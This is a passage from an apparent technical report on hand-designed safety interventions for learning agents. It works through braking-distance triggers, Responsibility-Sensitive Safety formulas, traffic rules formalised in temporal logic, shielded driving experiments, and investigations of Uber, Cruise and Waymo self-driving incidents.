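The designer in this example listed the right danger and chose a sensible response, but the car still crashes. On the wet road, the brakes remove only half of the car's kinetic energy in the distance available, so it crashes at about 71% of its original speed.

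Even on the dry road, a trigger distance of 19 metres is slightly too short. If the teacher checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between checks. It could be at 19.1 metres on one check, where the teacher does not intervene, and at 17.7 metres on the next, where braking is too late. The second half of the coverage condition rules out such jumps, and here it requires a trigger at about 20.4 metres.

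The NeurIPS reviewer's question about writing triggers without knowing the dynamics stems from this difficulty. Turchetta and colleagues answered that approximate, local knowledge may be enough.

The braking example partly supports that answer. The designer needs only an upper limit on the delay and a lower limit on the braking, not a model of the engine, the tyres or the rest of the city. A trigger at 32 or 33 metres, with the speed capped at 50, works on both the dry and the wet road.

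But the approximation has to err on the safe side everywhere the car goes. If the car might meet ice, the same reasoning gives a trigger distance of more than 100 metres, and a car in city traffic almost always has something within 100 metres in front of it. The paper's introduction also argues against relying on rough knowledge. It criticises other methods for assuming that similar actions have similar results, and cites autonomous driving, where a small change in the controls can make the difference between passing safely and colliding. Approximate knowledge is enough when there is a wide margin between acting too late and acting too early, but a narrow street often doesn't leave that margin.

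### A pedestrian behind a van

So far the teacher has known where the obstacle is. Now suppose a child steps into the road from behind a parked van, 10 metres in front of the car, which is again travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road. The car covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act, brakes for the last 3.1 metres, and hits the child at about 43 kilometres an hour.

A trigger for "pedestrian about to enter the road within 19 metres" would have described the danger correctly, but the teacher could not have used it. A trigger is a set of states, and the teacher has only sensor readings, which are the same whether or not a child is behind the van. The coverage proof assumes that the teacher recognises every trigger state when the student enters it.

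The designer can get around this by writing a trigger for something visible. The car can stop within 10 metres from about 33 kilometres an hour, so the teacher could slow it to that speed whenever it approaches a gap where someone might step out 10 metres ahead. The designer must then treat the parked van as a danger, even though the car is in no danger of hitting it.

*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) develops a general form of this idea by treating every point the robot can't see as a possible moving object. Each point becomes a disc that grows at the highest speed such an object could reach, so the designer needs to know only that speed. If a pedestrian can run at 3 metres per second, someone hidden up to 6.6 metres away could reach the car's path in the 2.2 seconds the car takes to stop.

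However, the discs keep growing until they cover all the free space, so no state counts as safe forever. Bouraine and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing no collisions in such surroundings requires questionable assumptions. They settle for a weaker guarantee that if a collision happens, the robot will already be at rest. They prove that their navigation method meets this guarantee and test the method in simulation. If every moving object followed the same rule, there would be no collisions, but pedestrians may not follow it.

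### Triggers that are too wide

A designer who is unsure where the danger begins can always make the triggers larger, because the coverage condition doesn't limit their size. But triggers that satisfy the condition can be so large that the student never learns to drive, for example if the teacher resets the car whenever it leaves its parking space.

Margins that look reasonable can also make a task impossible. If the teacher steps in whenever a car 1.8 metres wide has less than a metre of clearance on either side, the car needs 3.8 metres and can't use a 3-metre lane. On the Frozen Smiley map of Sextro and Loos, triggers one tile wide worked, but triggers two tiles wide made the task impossible.

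Methods that compute the boundary also make errors. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations of inevitable collision states are either overly conservative or fail to provide proper guarantees.

To check for this error, a designer has to determine whether the student can still finish the task. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate calculation, because a system that always stays safe may still never reach its goal. Its *reach-avoid tube* contains the states from which a controller can reach the goal within a set time without entering the failure set, whatever the disturbances. For a hand-written intervention, the designer would check whether some route leads from start to goal without passing through a trigger state. Such a route is easy to find by eye on a grid, but for a car the designer would have to know a good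 deal about how to drive it, which weakens the claim that whoever provides the safeguards needn't understand the task.

### Whether "all" means all

According to the 2021 note, the teacher must know all the modes of failure in advance. This is correct for a guarantee, and if anything it understates the requirement, because the designer must also know how each failure develops. But "all" can be read less strictly for two reasons.

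An incomplete set of triggers can still prevent most failures. In Lunar Lander, interventions with gaps cut training failures by a factor of more than 700. The trigger formula for the Wide intervention, for example, misses some sideways exits from the map, which count as failures. The funnel is only 0.4 high at the edge of the map, so a craft above that height can fly straight out without a rescue. The published counts don't separate these exits from crashes, so readers can't tell how much the gap mattered.

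A weaker version of the coverage proof applies to such cases. Suppose resets are always safe, and the chance of moving from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one in a single step is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance of failure in a run of $T$ steps is then at most $T\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a run of 1,000 steps has at most a one in a thousand chance of failing.

This makes small leaks tolerable if the designer knows they are small, but it doesn't help with an unlisted danger, which the bound doesn't count. Turchetta and colleagues could say that their interventions removed nearly all training failures because they also trained students without a teacher, who averaged more than a thousand failures each. Nobody will run that comparison with cars on a public road, so the designer of a car's triggers would have to estimate the remaining risk without it, including the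 risk from every danger they didn't think of.

A designer can also name a failure by category. "Any collision" covers pedestrians, cyclists, prams and fallen trees without listing them. Fraichard and Asama's definition likewise refers to obstacles in general. A single rule that compares the car's stopping distance with the distance to the nearest object ahead could replace a long list of separate triggers. The note's requirement looks much less hard to meet if "modes of failure" means a few such categories.

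Categories shorten the list of unsafe states, but they don't determine when the teacher must act. A rule that covers both walls and deer still needs an assumption about how fast obstacles move, and the sensors have to detect them. The car can also cause harm without hitting anything, for example by forcing a cyclist to swerve into someone else.

A broad category also includes harmless cases. A plastic bag blowing across the road is an object in the car's path, and a teacher that brakes hard for it may cause a rear-end collision. The designer then has to write an exception for bags, and another for anything the sensors might mistake for a bag.

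## What a set of interventions for city driving would have to cover

A designer who names dangers by category, such as "any collision", might hope to cover city driving with a few general rules. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care, is an attempt to do this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a self-driving technology supplier, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

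### Five rules and one formula

RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

A computer can't apply the first rule until someone decides how close is too close. RSS sets the minimum gap by imagining a bad case. The front car brakes hard, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The gap must be long enough to prevent a collision even then:

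$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is its highest acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the weakest braking it will then apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

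Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second. The response time is 1 second, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and the front car brakes at 8. If the rear car brakes at 4, it needs a gap of

$$d_{\min}=13.9+1.0+31.6-12.1\approx 34\text{ metres}.$$

If it brakes at 6, it needs only about 24 metres.

Used as an intervention, this rule triggers when the gap is shorter than $d_{\min}$. After the response time, the car brakes at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds this way never runs into the car ahead. The proof resembles the one for the coverage condition, but it also assumes that the driver ahead does not brake harder than $b_f$ or reverse.

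The rear car can't determine how hard the car ahead is able to brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 2.4 metres sooner, and a car following at the minimum gap could hit it. The designer could remove this risk by assuming that the car ahead can stop instantly, but the gap in the example would grow to 46 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads.

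### What the five rules leave to the designer

The formula covers two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. For cars driving towards each other, RSS adds their stopping distances together. With the same response time and acceleration, and both cars braking at 4 metres per second squared, two cars at 50 kilometres an hour need about 93 metres between them. Cars side by side need a sideways version of the formula, with its own limits on acceleration and braking. Junctions need a definition of which car is "in front" when their routes cross. Car parks have no routes, so RSS has to compare all the paths each car might take. By this point the paper has given 22 definitions, and it has not yet covered pedestrians or hidden objects.

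Some obvious rules are also wrong. For example, a car with a green light shouldn't drive into one that is stuck in the junction, so a designer would be wrong to write that the driver with the red light is always to blame. Under RSS, a green light therefore gives a car priority, but the car must still brake for one that is already in the junction.

The interventions need separate parameters and priority rules for pedestrians. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street, but on a faster road it assumes that someone on the pavement won't suddenly run out. The designer therefore needs a way to classify streets as well as detect pedestrians.

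RSS also counts a collision as a failure only if the car *causes* it, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible under RSS, and it was allowed to approach at normal speed. A designer who wants the car to slow down for a pedestrian who looks about to cross has to add that rule.

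Mobileye's web page *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* presents the five rules as a framework for any situation, "even those we cannot predict". This is plausible for an unfamiliar vehicle that moves within the assumed limits, since the distance formula doesn't depend on the type of vehicle. It is much less plausible for a flooded underpass, because the formal rules concern collisions between road users.

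### Traffic law in temporal logic

A car also has to obey traffic law. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have translated parts of German law into *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating when something must be true. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) presents nine rules for motorways, including safe distance, speed limits, unnecessary braking and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) presents five for junctions, covering stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. Both papers present a selection and refer readers to more rules online, so these numbers don't show how many rules a car needs in total.

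The stop-sign rule shows how much detail goes into one rule. In simplified form, it reads

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{crossing line}\wedge\text{stop sign}\wedge\neg\,\text{lights}\Rightarrow\mathbf{O}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(\text{line ahead}\wedge\text{standing})\big).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", or throughout the interval written beside it, and $\mathbf{O}$ means "at some earlier time". Before the car crosses the line at a stop sign, it must have stood still in front of the line for three seconds, unless a working traffic light controls the junction. The researchers also had to choose how close to the line the car must stop (1 metre) and the maximum speed that counts as standing still (0.1 metres per second). The motorway rules need about two dozen such values.

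The safe-distance rule also needs an exception. If another car cuts in, the gap may become too short through no fault of the car behind, so the motorway rule allows three seconds to restore it.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked eight of the nine motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, with each recording lasting several seconds. About 37% of the vehicles obeyed all eight. About 78% kept to the speed limits and 63% kept a safe distance, even though the distance check assumed a reaction time of just 0.3 seconds, which shortens the required gap. A teacher that intervened at every violation would have interrupted most of these drivers within seconds. A designer who wants to use a traffic rule as a trigger still has to decide which violations are dangerous enough to justify stepping in.

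Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll formalised rules for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), and described traffic rules as fuzzy and poorly defined. They found no earlier work with a consistent set of machine-readable rules for any one driving domain. Manas (2023) writes that formalising rules takes time and expertise in both traffic and logic, and that someone then has to connect the rules to sensor data. This supports the word "tedious" in the 2021 note, although it is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Some researchers now use language models to draft the formulas, and the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites several attempts.

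### What the city adds

The motorway rules assume that there are no junctions and that a barrier separates the two directions of traffic, so neighbouring lanes always run the same way. The junction rules drop these assumptions but leave out pedestrians, cyclists, crossings, trams, buses and signals from police officers. They also leave out congestion, waiting inside a junction and behaviour on the approach to one. The researchers list pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

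These omissions matter because many accidents happen at junctions. According to figures that Maierhofer and colleagues cite for Germany in 2019, mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents, and turning, reversing and joining traffic caused another 18.9%. Both kinds of accident occur mainly at junctions. Following too closely, the danger that the RSS formula handles neatly, caused 16.1%.

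The junction rules also assume an unobstructed view. On a motorway, a designer can require the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, which the Munich researchers set at 200 metres. In a city, a parked van may cut that distance to 10 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject assuming the worst about every hidden spot because the car would drive far too defensively, so the designer has to choose milder assumptions.

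Drivers in a city also negotiate with each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that RSS allows assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. Different rule-writers can draw that line differently. RSS lets a car pull out of a side road if the car with priority can stop in time, since the car on the side road might otherwise never get out in dense traffic. The Munich priority rule forbids the manoeuvre if the other car is within 15 metres and has to brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, so in slow traffic it can forbid a move that RSS permits.

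Local exceptions add more work. The junction rules use a table of 16 German traffic signs, each with a separate priority for turning left, going straight and turning right. One of these signs, a green arrow, lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, so the red-light rule needs an exception. The general structure may carry over to another country, but somebody has to write a new table.

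### When rules conflict

Sometimes a car has to break a traffic rule to stay safe. Mobileye gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. Under the fifth RSS rule, the car should swerve into the next lane, even across a line it may not normally cross, as long as the swerve doesn't cause another collision.

With $n$ rules, there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs in which one rule might have to take priority over the other. Ten rules have 45 pairs and 30 have 435. The nine motorway rules and five junction rules have 91 pairs between them, although many could never conflict, such as the ban on motorway U-turns and the stop-sign rule.

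Some rules can be designed not to conflict. On an ordinary multi-lane road, RSS computes a separate response to each nearby car. Each response limits how much the car may accelerate, so obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. Adding a sensible rule can still create a conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one in front.

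*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) suggests running formalised rules side by side to find possible conflicts. A computer could do much of that search, but a person would still have to decide which rule takes priority. *Rulebooks*, which both Munich papers mention, record such decisions by ranking the rules. One fixed ranking of 30 rules would settle all 435 pairs, but on a real street the ranking may depend on the situation. Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry may be reasonable on an empty road, but not when another car is coming.

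### Driving agents trained under written guards

On simple roads, a hand-designed shield can prevent collisions without making driving much less efficient. In the master's thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zoon (2021) trained agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to drive straight in one task and to avoid other vehicles on a straight road in another. One shield predicted the state after each action and checked whether it was safe. The other compared the action with that of a known safe policy and kept it within a safe range. Both shields prevented every collision during and after training, and the agents drove about as efficiently as unshielded ones or better. The tasks did not include motorway lane changes or city junctions.

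Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* extends their earlier safety mechanism for motorway lane changes to city junctions. The extension needed a separate safety check for junctions, and the learning agent had to observe 14 quantities beyond the 26 from an existing driving environment.

The student chose from 63 manoeuvres, each combining a lane, a direction at the next junction and a rate of acceleration. The guard first removed every manoeuvre that it couldn't verify as safe. A safe manoeuvre had to keep enough distance from other vehicles and end with an emergency plan, either to brake to a stop or to accelerate out of the junction and then brake. It also had to keep the car out of any part of the junction once another vehicle could reach it. If no manoeuvre passed, the car carried out its previous emergency plan.

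The researchers used about 5,000 recorded traffic scenes from three junctions in Aachen, Germany, and trained each agent for 500,000 steps. They also trained agents with only the lane check or only the junction check. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the agent reached its goal, then the share in which it caused a collision.

| Guard | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
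| Both checks | 29.9%; 0.0% | 25.3%; 0.0% | 28.8%; 0.0% |
| Lane check only | 75.8%; 1.9% | 54.6%; 4.6% | 71.2%; 2.4% |
| Junction check only | 43.3%; 4.5% | 30.4%; 4.9% | 51.7%; 2.4% |
| No safety check | 65.9%; 4.1% | 44.4%; 7.2% | 75.0%; 1.4% |

The full guard prevented every collision the agent would have caused, in both training and testing. But agents with the guard reached their goal in only 25% to 30% of test scenes, compared with 44% to 75% for agents without safety checks.

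Using only one of the two checks did not reliably reduce collisions. At Heckstraße, agents with one check caused collisions in 2.4% of scenes, compared with 1.4% for the agent with neither. The test set there had only about 290 scenes, so the difference is roughly seven collisions against four and could be chance. Neither check alone brought collisions close to zero at any junction, which fits the coverage condition. The lane check helped agents reach their goal more often at two of the three junctions, perhaps because they had fewer bad actions to try.

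The count of zero collisions also depends on what the researchers simplified or left out. They removed pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, gave the agent exact positions and speeds for every vehicle, and included no hidden vehicles. They discarded scenes whose starting state they couldn't verify as safe, and they didn't count collisions that other drivers caused. They also dropped a fourth, more complex junction because the guarded car mostly stopped there and couldn't reach its goal.

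Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to the cautious settings that the guarantee requires under their current assumptions. They expect that adding traffic rules would help, and early experiments at the fourth junction support this. A guard without priority rules has to allow for almost any approaching car entering the junction. Priority rules would let it rule out some of those movements. City driving therefore needs a long list of rules, some to prevent accidents and others to let the car make progress.

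*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator, more than 80% of which used model-free methods. It lists safety guarantees among the persistent challenges. CARLA now includes a safety module based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

### The case for a small written layer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Test-driving a car to check that it meets this standard would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even then, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing the test without one. Developers would have to repeat the test after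 any change to the planning software.

A short written rule is much easier to check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove that the RSS rules for following and braking prevent collisions. It then converted the model into Python code by a method that preserves the proof. The proof covers only movement along the road, so it doesn't apply to cars cutting in from another lane.

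The written layer doesn't depend on how the driving program chooses its actions, so an engineer could put it around a neural network and update the network without rewriting the layer. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* makes this case to car manufacturers, presenting RSS as a safeguard for any driving policy and a possible basis for a formal "seal of safety". The company believes that such cars would be responsible for accidents at a thousandth of the rate of human-driven ones, but this is a supplier's forecast. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, also present RSS as a check on the car's decisions and as a benchmark that regulators could apply to any manufacturer's technology.

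The Aachen results give this argument some support, since a learned driver inside a written guard caused no collisions. But an auditor can confirm that a car always keeps the required 34 metres without knowing whether its sensors will detect the car ahead, or whether that car will brake harder than 8 metres per second squared. RSS treats sensing errors as a separate problem, to be reduced with independent sensors.

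A wrong assumption is at least easy to find and correct when it is written down. If a car crashes because the one ahead braked at 10 m/s², investigators can trace the mistake to the value of $b_f$, and a regulator can require a higher one. There may be no single number to change in a neural network that has learned to follow too closely.

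## Road incidents in which a programmed response missed the case

Investigations of self-driving cars show how programmed triggers and responses fail on real streets. The cars ran driving systems that engineers had already built, not agents still in training, and two of the three companies operated them with nobody at the wheel. The cases are therefore evidence about how people design triggers and responses, not about reinforcement learning itself.

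### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car at about 70 kilometres an hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's log of the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

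The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its past positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal. The software also discarded an object's past positions whenever the classification changed, and with this pedestrian it changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
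|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

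According to the NTSB report, the software could use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing in the middle of the road, provided it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. In this incident, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The report's statement that the design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians is therefore a little too strong.

The software treated a predicted collision as an emergency if the car could avoid it only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or by changing its braking very abruptly. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, like an emergency stop set off by a plastic bag. After the delay, the software would brake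 hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit the pedestrian at 63 kilometres an hour.

The operator was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB gave her distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

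Triggering the brakes earlier would probably have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was a little under 50 metres away when the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits. Volvo, which made the car, had also fitted an automatic emergency brake, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its brake would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but the simulations suggest that a simple hand-written safeguard could have made up for a mistake in a more complicated one.

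Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a crash. It also made Volvo's automatic emergency braking available while Uber's own software was driving.

### A pull-over after a collision

The second case involves Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Autoblog (2023) reported that in October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the next lane, where a Cruise car could not stop in time and hit them. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do, and dragged the pedestrian along.

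A real collision triggered the car's programmed response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise's filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the response as a manoeuvre to minimise risk and disruption after a crash. Pulling over is sensible after many crashes, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another. But Cruise acknowledged, in a statement that NHTSA quotes, that the car might pull over when it should stay still, for example if it had just hit someone who was down on the road in front of it.

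Cruise halted its operations nationwide and recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles to correct the response. The recalled versions date back to October 2021, so Cruise vehicles may have been driving with the flaw for nearly two years before this crash revealed it.

### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for school buses in Austin but drove on while the signals were still active.

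Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software also had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo car was blocking the bus, so the car moved off to clear the way. The priority-vehicle rule existed before the update but had not conflicted with the rule that kept the car waiting.

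The first known incident happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so that waiting for the bus took precedence over keeping out of the way. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

The conflict between rules may not explain every incident. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a count that begins before the August update.

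The repair did not stop the incidents. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars that school year, including five after the company wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet.

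The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", which cancelled the car's correct response, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

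On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have worked where the recall did not, although some violations may have gone uncited.

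### Missing triggers, late triggers and wrong responses

Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 that help to classify these errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

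| Case | Missing trigger | Late trigger | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | No crossing path predicted while the classification kept changing | Emergency detected 1.2 seconds before impact | A second without braking, then a gentle slowdown |
| Cruise, San Francisco | | | Pulled over when it should have stayed still |
| Waymo, school buses in 2025 | | | Moved off to clear the way |
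| Waymo, school bus in January 2026 | Remote assistant wrongly reported no active signals | | |
| Waymo, flooded roads | | | Slowed without stopping |
| Waymo, construction zones | Zone not recognised | | Gave priority to other hazards |

Most of the errors are wrong responses, but the proportion doesn't mean much, because there are only a handful of cases and investigators can trace a wrong response more easily than a trigger that nobody wrote. The cases still complicate the 2021 note's claim that the teacher must know every mode of failure. The designers at all three companies knew that cars can hit pedestrians, and Waymo's had even provided for floods, the earlier example of a danger that nobody listed. They missed circumstances in which the planned response to a known danger was wrong. The coverage condition doesn't catch such mistakes, because the proof that uses it assumes every rescue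 works.

Someone defending the note could fairly count "a pedestrian on the ground in front of the car after a collision" as another failure mode, one that Cruise left off its list. The designer would then have to list combinations of circumstances as well as kinds of accident, which would make the list much longer.

### Crash rates

A few bad incidents can't show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees, covers 56.7 million miles driven with no one behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crash rates for eleven types of crash with human benchmarks built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data.

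eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

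The study's ties to Waymo are a reason for caution, but the reductions are large. However, they are much weaker evidence about deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours. At that rate, a driver averaging 30 miles an hour would be expected to have about two fatal accidents in 56.7 million miles, with about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since then, 271.3 million miles through June 2026 by Waymo's own count.

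Crash rates also leave out most of the school bus incidents, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone hasn't crashed. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo's cars may do better, but Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encounters.

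A car can have a low crash rate even if its list of triggers is incomplete, because most driving consists of situations its designers provided for. If it handles those better than a person does, it can be safer on average and still fail in a situation most people would handle easily. But one software error can affect every car in a fleet, whereas a driver who misunderstands the school bus law endangers only the children on that driver's route.

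### Hazards that nobody has found yet

Safety engineers treat a broken part differently from a design that works as intended but doesn't suit the situation. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the second kind of problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The Tempe crash seems to be of this kind, since Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

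Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For a known hazard, they can improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then test the result. They can't write a test for an unknown hazard, so they search for such hazards through long test drives, varied simulations and monitoring of cars already on the road. Once they find one, they treat it like any other known hazard. To meet the standard, they must show that the remaining risk, including the risk from hazards they haven't found, is acceptably low.

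Showing this for rare events takes a lot of driving. Suppose an accident has probability $p$ on each trip and hasn't happened in $n$ independent trips. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its records include no earlier case of a test car hitting a pedestrian while driving itself. Even if conditions on all those trips had matched those of the fatal one, they would have shown only that the risk was below about one in 17,000 per trip. A fleet making 100 such trips a day could still have a fatal accident every six months.

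Monitoring reveals some of the remaining hazards, but only after something has gone wrong. Waymo began its school bus update 44 days after the first known incident. Its cars drove more than 12 million miles in between, based on the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for the fleet that autumn. The first repair may also be inadequate. According to NHTSA, Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June 2026, after the construction-zone recall, and started returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California. The state then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and suspended its freeway rides in every city.

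Fixing failures after they happen can't meet the requirement that a student never fail during training. If the designer has missed ten failure modes, and each is discovered only when it causes harm, the student will cause harm at least ten times even if every fix works the first time. Searching for failures before deployment can find some of these modes, and a second safeguard can turn some of the remaining failures into near misses. Waymo reported that its ordinary collision avoidance kept working while its cars passed school buses, so a car that made the wrong decision about a bus could still avoid hitting a child.

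A learning student adds another difficulty because its behaviour keeps changing. At Waymo, one update to the predictions made a harmless rule dangerous, and a student in training may update its policy thousands of times. A trigger based on measured distance and speed doesn't depend on those updates, but if a trigger uses predictions that the student is still learning, the designer has to recheck it whenever those predictions change.

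## Deriving interventions from a model and a written rule

Engineers at Uber, Cruise and Waymo wrote triggers and responses for situations they had anticipated. Shielding automates part of that work. A person writes a model of how the environment behaves and a rule about what must never happen, and an algorithm computes which actions to block in each state.

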